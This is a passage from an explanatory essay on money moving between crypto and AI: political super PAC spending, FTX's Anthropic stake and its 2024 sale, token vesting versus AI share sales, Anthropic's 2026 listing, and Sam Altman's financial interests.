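Paradigm remained a crypto investor. It raised another crypto fund in June 2024, but at $850 million it was about a third the size of the 2021 fund. The dispute probably mattered more as a sign of the mood than for the money involved, because I know of no evidence that Paradigm moved a large part of its 2021 fund into AI.

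Andreessen Horowitz invested heavily in both crypto and AI. Its crypto arm managed $7.6 billion by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The firm also reportedly bought OpenAI shares in 2021. In March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI, and that December it led a much larger one in Mistral AI. In April 2024 it raised $7.2 billion for fields other than crypto, including $1.25 billion for software infrastructure and $1 billion for apps, the two funds that do much of its AI investing. Limited partners could back these investments through separate funds, without taking money out of the crypto arm.

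### Why investors crowd into the same deals

Venture investors lose more by missing a great company than by backing a bad one. If a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, any failure costs it $5 million. If it turns down a company that would have made 50 times its money, it misses a gain of $245 million, more than twice the size of the whole fund. So when a field might produce a company like that, overpaying for a stake can look like the smaller mistake.

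Managers may also copy each other to protect their reputations, even when their own information points the other way, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). A failure shared with everyone else looks more like bad luck than incompetence. FTX fits this well. Sequoia, Paradigm, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan all bought shares, and none of them insisted on a board seat. Sequoia's own profile described Bankman-Fried playing a video game while he pitched to its partners by video call in 2021, during which one of them typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" in the chat.

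Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype pushes investors to commit quickly by making them feel that an opportunity is about to close, and that a vague promise attracts more kinds of investor than a precise one. He adds that promises about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, lie so far in the future that nobody can check them yet. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether these feelings change what investors pay. Its argument also seems more persuasive for the earliest stage of the AI boom than for the whole of it, since companies like Anthropic now have paying customers.

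There is better evidence on how large inflows of money affect venture capital. In *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner studied more than 4,000 investments made between 1987 and 1995. They found that when inflows to venture funds doubled, the prices funds paid for start-ups rose by 7% to 21%. The companies bought at higher prices were no more likely to succeed, so the extra money mostly raised the price of the same sort of company.

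Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf took a more favourable view of funding booms in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). The paper found that start-ups first funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached a stock market listing were worth more and had produced more patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf thought that plentiful money lets investors try riskier ideas, because investors can count on others to fund the next stage. That sounds a lot like the situation of AI model developers, which need several huge rounds of funding before anyone knows whether they will make a profit.

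A 2008 study by Gompers, Lerner and two colleagues found that when an industry became fashionable, the firms with the most experience in it increased their investments most, and their success rate hardly fell. This is a good reason not to treat every rush as blind imitation. It also suggests that a crypto specialist moving into AI, as Paradigm wanted to, would start at a disadvantage.

During the crypto boom, funds spread their money over thousands of small deals, whereas investors in AI are mostly crowding into a small number of very large companies. A start-up outside that group may not benefit from the AI boom at all. In the first nine months of 2026, worldwide venture funding reached $698 billion, but the number of deals fell by 23%.

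### Fairshake and Leading the Future

The clearest example of the same investor shifting money from crypto to AI is in political donations. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders are major donors to both Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political network, and Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI. Both consist of super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

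Fairshake, which began in late 2023, developed the method of collecting a very large sum from a few companies, spending heavily against politicians who want strict rules, and supporting friendly Republicans and Democrats through separate committees. Its advertisements usually do not mention crypto, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a page in a database built from official filings by the writer Molly White, a critic of the crypto and AI industries. Crypto committees spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including $40 million in Ohio, where Senator Sherrod Brown, a sceptic of crypto, lost his seat. His defeat frightened other politicians, which was a main aim of the spending.

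Leading the Future copied this structure when it launched in August 2025, and Fairshake's spokesman helped run it. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists a lead committee, one arm for each party and a committee added later to support candidates who favour data centres. The network's main goal is a single set of federal rules that would override stricter state laws.

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
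|---|---|---|
| Launched | Late 2023 | August 2025 |
| Largest donors, 2025–26 | Coinbase, $64.3m; the crypto company Ripple, $48.5m; Andreessen Horowitz, $24m | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50m; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25m |
| Raised by all its committees, 2025–26 | $147.1m | $80.8m |
| Spent, 2025–26 | $154.5m | $37.6m |
| Most expensive opponent | Sherrod Brown, Ohio, who won | Alex Bores, New York, who lost |

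Andreessen Horowitz gave the crypto political network Fairshake about $47 million in the previous election cycle. It gave roughly half that for 2026, and its founders gave twice as much to the AI network as the firm gave to Fairshake. The firm still supports crypto, but its political priorities have clearly changed.

Leading the Future has sometimes appeared to have more money than it did. The committee said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS (2026), but the large donations that Citation Needed lists for those months total about $50 million. Pledges and gifts to an affiliated non-profit, which does not have to name its donors, may account for the difference.

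Neither network did well in the elections of November 2026. Crypto committees spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, the most the industry has spent on any race, but he won. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of the 18 close ones. About half of Fairshake's spending went on candidates who lost.

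Leading the Future spent its largest sum, about $8 million, trying to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a June primary for a safe Democratic seat in the state. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, so the network gained little. It then became more cautious. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the direct spending by AI committees had gone to close general-election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on their biggest such race, backing the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

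The losses may be partly due to a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. About three quarters of the crypto money went to help Republicans, so the spending would probably have done badly even if voters had no opinion about crypto. Public opinion on AI is easier to see, because voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day.

AI companies also disagree about what they want from government, while crypto companies had no comparable split. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supports stricter safeguards and spent about $15 million on Bores's side in New York. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million from AI committees against $170.5 million from crypto ones, but the AI total includes both camps, which were partly spending against each other.

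Crypto's political money helped produce a friendlier Congress after 2024, but it has not secured everything the industry wanted. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that the Senate voted in September 2026 against advancing the Clarity Act, a major crypto bill, because Democrats opposed it. After the elections, Fairshake had $67.4 million left and Leading the Future had just over $20 million. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

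## Who gained from FTX's investment in Anthropic?

The investors who bought FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 gained far more than anyone else. FTX's group paid $500 million for the shares in 2021. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy estate sold them for about $1.34 billion to help repay creditors. When Anthropic's first day of stock market trading ended in November 2026, the same shares were worth about $43.3 billion. Roughly 2% of the gain had gone to FTX's creditors and 98% to the buyers, at least on paper.

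### A stake bought with customers' money

Accounts differ on the date and size of the investment. Techopedia's *FTX Plans to Sell $1.4B Stake in AI Startup Anthropic* gives April 2022 and about $530 million. FTX's court filing gives October 2021 and $500 million, according to the crypto news site Unchained. The filing is better evidence because the estate had the group's records. Anthropic announced the funding round in April 2022, which probably explains the later date.

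The six-month difference matters because bitcoin was within weeks of its peak in October 2021. The earlier date also means Anthropic had the money before it built the first version of Claude, so FTX may have helped pay for the chatbot that OpenAI was hurrying to beat.

Sam Bankman-Fried had personal reasons to choose Anthropic. He and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, moved in the same circles and shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes Anthropic at the time as a laboratory of about 40 people. It had raised $124 million earlier that year, and no large technology company backed it. FTX invested four times as much and received about 13.56% of the company.

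The money belonged to FTX's customers. Prosecutors found that FTX had secretly passed their deposits to Alameda Research, which spent them on risky trades, houses, political donations and start-ups, including Anthropic. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023.

Anthropic's value was already rising by the time of Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, and his lawyers hoped to present the investment as proof of his business judgement. Prosecutors asked the judge to exclude evidence of Anthropic's increased value. Taking customers' money by deceit is fraud even if the thief invests it well, so their case did not depend on whether the bet paid off. Judge Lewis Kaplan took that view when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in March 2024, comparing him to a thief who wins in Las Vegas with stolen money and expects a lighter sentence because he can now pay it back.

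### How the estate sold the shares

In February 2024, the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell its stake in Anthropic, which had shrunk to 7.84% because the company had issued new shares to other investors. Unchained reported that the estate wanted to benefit from the popularity of AI and avoid further dilution. Its lawyers asked for the option to sell in parts and at different times. They blacked out the price they hoped to get because they feared that publishing it would discourage higher offers, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. The judge approved the sale after FTX reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected, according to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*.

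In March 2024 the estate sold about two thirds of the shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. Two months later it sold the rest for $452 million.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Shares bought | Value at the first day's close, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC, an affiliate of Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala | $500m | 16.6m | $16.1bn |
| Jane Street, a US trading firm | $100m | 3.3m | $3.2bn |
| DAMAC, a Dubai property group | $50m | 1.67m | $1.6bn |
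| Funds managed by Fidelity | about $45m | nearly 1.5m | about $1.4bn |

The last column multiplies the shares by ten, to allow for a later share split, and by the closing price of $97.17. It assumes each buyer kept everything it bought. The amounts for ATIC and Jane Street come from The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, which is based on court documents.

Those documents contradict some of the coverage of the listing. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street, which once employed Bankman-Fried, spent the whole $1.34 billion, but it bought about a fourteenth of the stake. The $35 billion in her headline is close to what FTX's entire stake would have been worth at the top of the price range Anthropic proposed before it listed. Jane Street also invested in later funding rounds, so its total holding is probably worth more than $3.2 billion.

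DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, has also given a high figure, saying that his holding is now worth about $3 billion. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that Forbes puts it at $1.9 billion, with nearly three quarters coming from the FTX estate. Forbes's figure fits the share count better, since DAMAC's shares from the estate were worth just under $1.5 billion at the end of the second day's trading. Sajwani says he has bought more in every funding round since, but DAMAC has not published the size of its holding.

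### From $11 a share to $97

FTX's group paid about $11.23 each for its 44,539,240 shares, and the estate sold them for almost exactly $30 each. That doesn't seem to have been a fire-sale price. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a price history from a marketplace for private companies' shares, shows Google paying the same price in October 2023 and Amazon in March 2024.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Anthropic had carried out a ten-for-one split on 17 September, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reports, so FTX's 44.5 million shares would have become 445 million, worth about $43.2 billion at that closing price. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO*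 (2026), an AI-generated article on a crypto news site, gives nearly the same figure, $43.3 billion.

Eastmoney mentions only Anthropic's two main classes of ordinary share, but FTX had owned preferred shares, which investors can exchange for ordinary ones. The exchange rate normally adjusts after a split, so each preferred share would have become ten ordinary shares.

The prices before and after the split support this. In May 2026 investors paid $589.01 a share, valuing Anthropic at $965 billion. Six months later Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the listing, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, which would have valued the company at up to about $1.4 trillion. Without a split, these prices would mean that a share had lost almost 90% of its value while the company became more valuable.

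| Date | Event | Price in today's shares | Value of FTX's original holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | FTX's group buys | $1.12 | $0.5bn |
| May 2023 | Funding round | $1.12 | $0.5bn |
| March–May 2024 | Estate sells | $3.00 | $1.34bn |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $5.61 | $2.5bn |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $14.10 | $6.3bn |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $25.91 | $11.5bn |
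| May 2026 | Funding round | $58.90 | $26.2bn |
| 19 November 2026 | First day's close | $97.17 | $43.3bn |
| 20 November 2026 | Second day's close | $88.91 | $39.6bn |

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's share price was exactly what FTX had paid. The stake was worth 2.7 times its cost when FTX's estate sold it, and its value then rose another 32-fold. The closing price on the second day of trading, given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), reduced the value of the holding by $3.7 billion.

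### Why $117.6 billion is wrong

EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger estimate by multiplying the 7.84% stake by $1.5 trillion, a valuation that investors were discussing in October 2026. But 7.84% was FTX's share in January 2024, and Anthropic has issued many shares since then. The article acknowledges that the calculation ignores later dilution, but the headline omits this caveat.

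The share count shows that the estimate is about three times too high. If FTX's 44.5 million shares were 7.84% of Anthropic, the company had about 568 million shares, or 5.7 billion after the split. This "fully diluted" total includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. Gulf News reports a valuation of $1.7 trillion at the listing, which at $97.17 a share implies about 17.5 billion shares. FTX's 445 million would therefore have been about 2.5% of the company, worth about $38 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

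Cameron's lower valuation of $1.27 trillion at the first day's close appears to leave out most of the shares still owed to staff. With that share count, FTX's holding would have been 3.4% of Anthropic, still less than half of 7.84%.

Between 2021 and January 2024, dilution cut FTX's share of Anthropic by more than two fifths, yet the value of its holding more than doubled. A new investor's cash goes into the company, so existing owners have a smaller share of a more valuable company. They lose only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. Avoiding dilution was therefore a weak reason for the estate to sell quickly, and uncertainty about Anthropic's future was a much better one.

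### What FTX's customers got back

US bankruptcy law generally values a claim on the day the company files. For FTX that was 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market, and the court set the value of one bitcoin at about $16,900. Many customers argued that they had owned bitcoin and should get back either bitcoin or its current price. Blockworks reported in early 2024 that FTX users were asking the court to reject the November 2022 values, but the court kept those values.

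The repayment plan, approved in October 2024, offered customers with claims of up to $50,000 about 119% of their claim in cash. A customer who had left one bitcoin on FTX would get about $20,000. When the first payments came in February 2025, $20,000 bought roughly a fifth of a bitcoin. Even after the December 2026 crash, it would buy less than half of one.

Larger customers waited longer. The liquidators of FTX's Bahamas company, FTX Digital Markets, set a payment date of 30 September 2025 for them, almost three years after the collapse (*Notice of Distribution Record Date for the next Distribution*, 2025).

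The Anthropic sale helped to fund the repayments, but it supplied less than a tenth of the $14.7 billion or more that the estate expected to distribute. FTX's customers were repaid in dollars and missed the large gains from crypto's recovery and Anthropic's rise. Their deposits had paid for the Anthropic shares, but few of them could have bought those shares in 2024, when most were still waiting for their money.

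### Should the estate have waited?

Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, and the figures seem to support him. The estate sold its last Anthropic shares about nine months before it first paid customers. The whole stake sold for $1.34 billion, but it would have been worth $2.5 billion at the March 2025 funding round and $6.3 billion by the September 2025 payment to customers. The estate could also have sold half and kept half.

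The estate still had reasons to sell its Anthropic shares in 2024. Its job was to repay people who had not chosen to take a risk, and nobody knew then that Anthropic would succeed. The shares had no public market, and a bad year could have left the estate unable to sell them at a reasonable price. Customers' claims were fixed in dollars, so they would have suffered if the shares had fallen, but much of a $43 billion windfall might have gone to FTX's shareholders, because money left after creditors receive their claims and interest normally goes to a company's owners. The estate also needed certainty because it was preparing a plan that promised specific payments to millions of people.

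The estate's other big sale that spring shows how misleading hindsight can be. It sold tens of millions of tokens of solana, another cryptocurrency, for about $64 each, well below the market price, because the buyers had to wait years to resell them. The sale looked like a terrible mistake when solana later rose above $250, but by 20 November 2026 the price was $68.50, according to Basis Desk's ticker. A buyer who still held the tokens had gained about 7% in two and a half years.

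I think the estate was right to sell, given what it knew, though keeping a small part of the Anthropic stake would have been defensible. Bankman-Fried's complaint also leaves out the reason for the sale. His customers had asked for their money in November 2022, and he had spent some of it on shares that he couldn't quickly turn into cash.

### How far one deal can be generalised

FTX's investment funded an important AI developer with crypto money more than a year before ChatGPT. Anthropic gained directly, since it received $500 million when it was small and kept the money after FTX failed. But according to Stanford, that was only about 1% of what US AI companies raised in 2021.

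The deal also fits poorly with the idea that investors left crypto for AI after the crash, because FTX invested in Anthropic while crypto was booming. When FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024, $1.34 billion moved the other way, from investors who wanted a stake in AI to FTX's creditors.

The Anthropic investment was also unusual because Bankman-Fried took the money for it without asking its owners. People remember the deal because it succeeded. FTX's group made nearly 500 investments, worth about $5 billion in total, and put more than twice as much into Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin mining company, as into Anthropic. The estate later sued to recover the money invested in Genesis.

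## How do founders, staff and early backers get paid?

Crypto insiders can usually start selling their tokens about a year after launch, whether or not the project has customers. AI insiders have to wait until somebody arranges a share sale. FTX's estate had the same problem with its Anthropic shares, which it could sell only to private buyers. But the wait in AI is often shorter than people assume, and some founders have made hundreds of millions of dollars within three years from businesses with very little revenue.

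### From a token sale to cash

A token project usually starts with a white paper, a document that describes what the team plans to build and how many tokens will exist. A short program on a blockchain such as Ethereum then creates the tokens in minutes, so the whole supply can exist long before the product does.

The team decides who gets the tokens. It normally keeps some for founders and staff, sets some aside for future users and sells some to venture funds, often at a low price and before the tokens exist. The public gets tokens later, either by buying them in an initial coin offering (ICO) or by receiving them free in an "airdrop", which attracts users and publicity.

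The tokens then need a market. Large exchanges choose which tokens to list, but some exchanges are programs on a blockchain where anyone can open a market without permission. Projects often lend tokens to market makers, which are trading firms that constantly offer to buy and sell so that customers can trade whenever they like.

Insiders usually earn their tokens gradually under a vesting schedule, and may not sell them during a lock-up. Often they can sell nothing for a year, and the tokens are then released in small daily or monthly portions over two or three years. Insiders can sell released tokens on the same exchanges as everyone else. The business doesn't have to make a profit or be sold first, and other investors don't have to approve.

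### What happens to one billion tokens

Suppose a project creates 1 billion tokens. It sells 10% to the public at $1 each, keeps 40% for founders, staff and early backers, and holds 50% in reserve. The sale raises $100 million. Only the 100 million tokens that the public bought are trading, so the market value is also $100 million. The fully diluted valuation counts every token that will ever exist, so it is $1 billion. The insiders' tokens are worth $400 million on paper, four times what the public paid.

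If excited buyers push the price to $3, the insiders' paper wealth rises to $1.2 billion. The buyers may have spent only a few million dollars, because few tokens are available to trade and the latest trade sets the price used to value every token.

Now suppose the insiders can sell nothing for 12 months and then receive equal monthly portions for two years. About 16.7 million tokens reach them each month, a sixth of the number that was trading at launch. If the insiders sell all of these, new buyers must spend $400 million over the two years to keep the price at $1. If the market value stays at $100 million instead, the price falls as follows:

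| Months after launch | Tokens in circulation | Price | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 100m | $1.00 | $1bn |
| 18 | 200m | $0.50 | $500m |
| 24 | 300m | $0.33 | $333m |
| 36 | 500m | $0.20 | $200m |

People who bought in the public sale have lost 80%, but the insiders have collected about $155 million, nearly all of it from later buyers who paid more than the final price.

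Real prices rarely move this neatly. Release dates are usually public, so traders may sell in advance, and the price may hardly change on the release date. Insiders may also keep their tokens. But the $100 million market value at launch leaves out nine tenths of the supply.

A founder who owns 20% of an AI start-up that investors value at $1 billion has shares worth $200 million on paper, the same as the tokens of a crypto founder who holds half of the insiders' allocation in the example above. The crypto founder would collect almost $80 million, even though the token lost most of its value. The AI founder has no market to sell in, so she gets nothing yet. If an investor set that valuation by paying $100 million for 10% of the company, the money went to the company.

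She may also get less than 20% if the company is sold, because venture investors usually have a right to recover their money first. If this start-up later sells for $150 million, the investor takes back $100 million and the other shareholders divide the remaining $50 million, of which the founder gets about $11 million. If it sells for $100 million or less, she gets nothing.

### How token projects and their buyers did

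The most careful research covers an earlier crypto boom, the initial coin offerings (ICOs) of 2017 and 2018. In *Initial Coin Offerings* (2020), Sabrina Howell, Marina Niessner and David Yermack studied more than 1,500 offerings that together raised $12.9 billion. They compared what the issuers had disclosed and promised with whether each business survived and how many people it employed.

Projects did better when they disclosed more about themselves, when insiders made credible commitments, such as accepting a vesting schedule, and when they showed other signs of quality, such as earlier backing from venture investors. Projects whose tokens reached an exchange also went on to employ more people. Since exchanges may pick better projects, the researchers used a statistical method that isolates differences in listing unrelated to quality, and concluded that the listing itself caused some of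 the growth. This is the best evidence in favour of tokens, because it suggests that an early market can help a real business.

The study doesn't show that token buyers made money. *Digital Tulips?* (2021), by Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky, examines buyers' returns using data on 4,003 completed and planned ICOs. On average, tokens opened on an exchange 16 days after their sale, at 179% above the sale price. The average gain was 82% after adjusting for the rise in the crypto market and counting tokens that did not list within 60 days as total losses. But an earlier version of the paper found that only about 44% of the start-ups still had active Twitter accounts in the fifth month after their sale. Many buyers who sold quickly could therefore have made money even from projects that were about to disappear.

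Paul Momtaz (2020), in a separate study also called *Initial Coin Offerings*, found that tokens gained an average of 8.2% on their first day of trading, but about 40% of them fell that day.

Later token launches mostly sold large amounts to venture funds and left only a small supply for the public. Binance's research arm estimated in May 2024 that only about 12% of the fully diluted value of tokens launched that year was in circulation, and that about $155 billion worth of tokens would be unlocked by 2030. Memento Research, which tracked 118 tokens launched in 2025, found that by December about 85% were below their launch valuation and the typical token had lost about 70%. Crypto prices had fallen generally since October, so token design is only part of the explanation. Even so, people who bought at launch did far worse than the average ICO buyer in 2017.

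### Selling shares before a listing

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, or rights to receive them, which usually vest over four years. Shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, handles a company's shares only with that company's explicit approval, and Anthropic warned people against buying its shares in unapproved deals.

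The main way round this is a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell some of their shares to chosen investors or buys the shares itself. The company sets the price, the date and the maximum each person can sell. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had not yet made a profit and was losing billions of dollars a year.

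Some Anthropic staff also sold early. In March 2025 the company offered to buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, up to a fifth of their holding and $2 million each. Someone who sold $2 million of shares at that month's split-adjusted price of $5.61 gave up shares worth nearly $30 million at the November 2026 listing price. Selling may still have been sensible, since nobody could be sure in early 2025 that Anthropic would list.

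OpenAI's staff still depend on sales like these. Altman decided against a listing in 2026 because he thought concerns about AI safety made it the wrong time (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

### Licence-and-hire deals

AI founders can also get cash when a large company hires them and pays for a licence to their start-up's technology. The start-up uses the fee to pay its shareholders and continues to exist, though often without its leaders. A licence combined with job offers can usually go ahead at once, whereas a large takeover normally has to wait for a review by US competition authorities, which can take months.

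In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection, along with most of its roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection was two years old and had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier at a valuation of about $4 billion, but its chatbot earned almost nothing. Its investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money, a poor return by the standards of the AI boom but much better than most buyers of a failed token got. Britain's competition authority ruled that the deal was a merger but allowed it.

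Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion. It hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of the 130 staff. Investors who had backed the company at a $1 billion valuation in March 2023 received about two and a half times their money in 17 months. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. Character.AI had millions of users but little revenue, and Google mainly wanted Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

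Staff can lose out in these deals, because the buyer chooses whom to hire. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and about 40 others. Many of the roughly 250 people who remained feared that their shares would be worth little. A few days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and promised all the remaining staff a share of the money.

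If a large company paid a $1 billion licence fee to the start-up in the earlier example, and all of it went to shareholders, the founder would receive about $200 million. She wouldn't have to wait for the start-up to make a profit or list its shares.

### Who could sell in Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. It announced a sale of 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. According to Anthropic (2026), this raised the total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

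Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and received about $280 million. Together they sold about 23.6 million shares, roughly 2% of the offering. That equals the total sold by all existing owners, so nobody else sold in the offering itself. The sale was unusual, because existing owners had sold nothing in the year's other big technology listings, SpaceX and the chip company Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

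Strong demand before the listing also raised the price from the $70 to $78 Anthropic first proposed, which added about $30 million to each founder's sale, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The founders still own most of their shares, and Dario Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his. The day after the debut, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each founder kept about $20 billion worth. All seven have pledged 80% of their shares to charitable causes, though the pledges are not legally binding.

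The usual lock-up after a US listing is 180 days and covers nearly all existing owners. Anthropic released its shares in stages instead:

| Who | When | How much they may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | In the listing, at $83 | About 3.4m shares each |
| Other directors and officers, current and former staff, consultants | First day of trading, 19 November 2026 | 10% of their locked shares, up to 315m in total |
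| Larger holders | From 15 December 2026 | Up to 303m shares at first, with more every two or three weeks |
| Staff | After Anthropic reports its 2026 results | Another 35% |
| Founders | About 180 days after the debut | 29% of their remaining shares |

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity at the time of the listing, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Most employees probably held much less than the average, because staff who joined early received shares when they were cheap. A typical 10% sale on the first day was therefore probably worth much less than the $4.4 million that the average implies. Nobody outside the company knows how many sold, since ordinary employees don't have to report their trades.

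Like a token launch, Anthropic's listing put only a small part of the company on sale, about 8.4%. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that later releases of shares could push the price down. Insiders and backers will be free to sell about 1.6 billion shares by early February 2027, more than the listing put on the market, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. If everyone sold, the shares available to the public would grow from about 8% of the company to a third, compared with growth from 10% to 50% in the token example.

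Buyers of Anthropic's shares had better protection than most token buyers. They could read audited accounts and the full schedule for releasing locked-up shares in the prospectus, and they were buying part of a business with about $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Early backers must also wait for their shares to come out of lock-up. One of them, the investment firm Iconiq, has put more than $6 billion into Anthropic since 2025 and has a stake worth more than $26 billion.

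### Sam Altman's tokens

Sam Altman is the best-known founder in both fields. In 2019 he co-founded Worldcoin, which is developed mainly by a private company, Tools for Humanity. Worldcoin scans people's irises with a metal sphere, the Orb, and gives each person digital proof that they are a unique human, on the theory that websites will need a way to tell people from bots. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups* (2023) noted that the project was presented as a remedy for problems caused by AI tools like ChatGPT, so Altman was helping to create the problems that Worldcoin promised to solve.

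The token, WLD, launched on 24 July 2023 with a planned supply of 10 billion. Worldcoin set aside 75% for users and other community purposes, 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the development team and 1.7% as a company reserve. Insiders' combined share was 25%, up from the 20% announced earlier. Worldcoin explained the increase by saying the network had been more "complex and costly" to build than expected, according to CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023). The extra 5% was worth about $1.4 billion at the launch-day price.

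Worldcoin offered the token free to people outside the US who had verified themselves. Fortune (2023) reported that it reached $3.31 that morning and then traded at about $2.76, which gave it a market value of $296 million. That implies about 107 million tokens were in circulation. Kaiko, a crypto data company, found that Worldcoin had lent 100 million to market makers, so ordinary users held only a few million. At $2.76, the fully diluted valuation was $27.6 billion, 93 times the market value, and the insiders' 2.5 billion tokens were worth $6.9 billion on paper.

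Insiders' tokens were to stay locked for 12 months and then become available in equal daily portions over the next 24 months, according to ChainCatcher's *Worldcoin Token Economics Released*. Insiders therefore could not sell when WLD more than doubled within days in February 2024, after OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, or when it reached a record of nearly $12 in March. The main link between Worldcoin and OpenAI was Altman. OpenAI does not own Worldcoin, and Sora had nothing to do with iris scans.

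When the releases began in July 2024, the price was a little over $2. Tools for Humanity had just extended the schedule for 80% of the insiders' tokens from three years to five, which cut the daily release from about 3.3 million tokens to 2 million. The price kept falling anyway, to around 50 cents by the end of 2025, about 96% below its record. Tools for Humanity doesn't have to publish how many tokens Altman owns or has sold, so his gain is unknown.

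### Altman's interests in OpenAI

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI directly but has a small indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run. He told jurors in May 2026 that he had given $3.75 million to OpenAI when it began and later gave employees equity interests worth several times that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI's non-profit paid him about $76,000 in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a stake worth about $30 billion, according to The Journal's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*.

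Altman now regrets having no equity in OpenAI. In an interview described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), he called the lack of equity a "trust-destroying thing", meaning that people find it hard to trust a chief executive whose motives they can't understand.

Sam Altman can still gain from OpenAI's growth through his stakes in other companies. At the end of 2025 he held $1.7 billion of the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million of the payments company Stripe and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. All three had deals with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Helion has no revenue, so its value depends heavily on expected future sales, and OpenAI could become a large customer. Altman testified that he suggested to OpenAI's board in late 2022 that it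 work with Helion, but took no part in approving the 2024 agreement for either company. Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine his interests.

Elon Musk, whose lawsuit revealed much of this, is a competitor with his own reasons to attack Altman. The holdings are still a conflict of interest, and I think outsiders could have judged ordinary OpenAI shares more easily.

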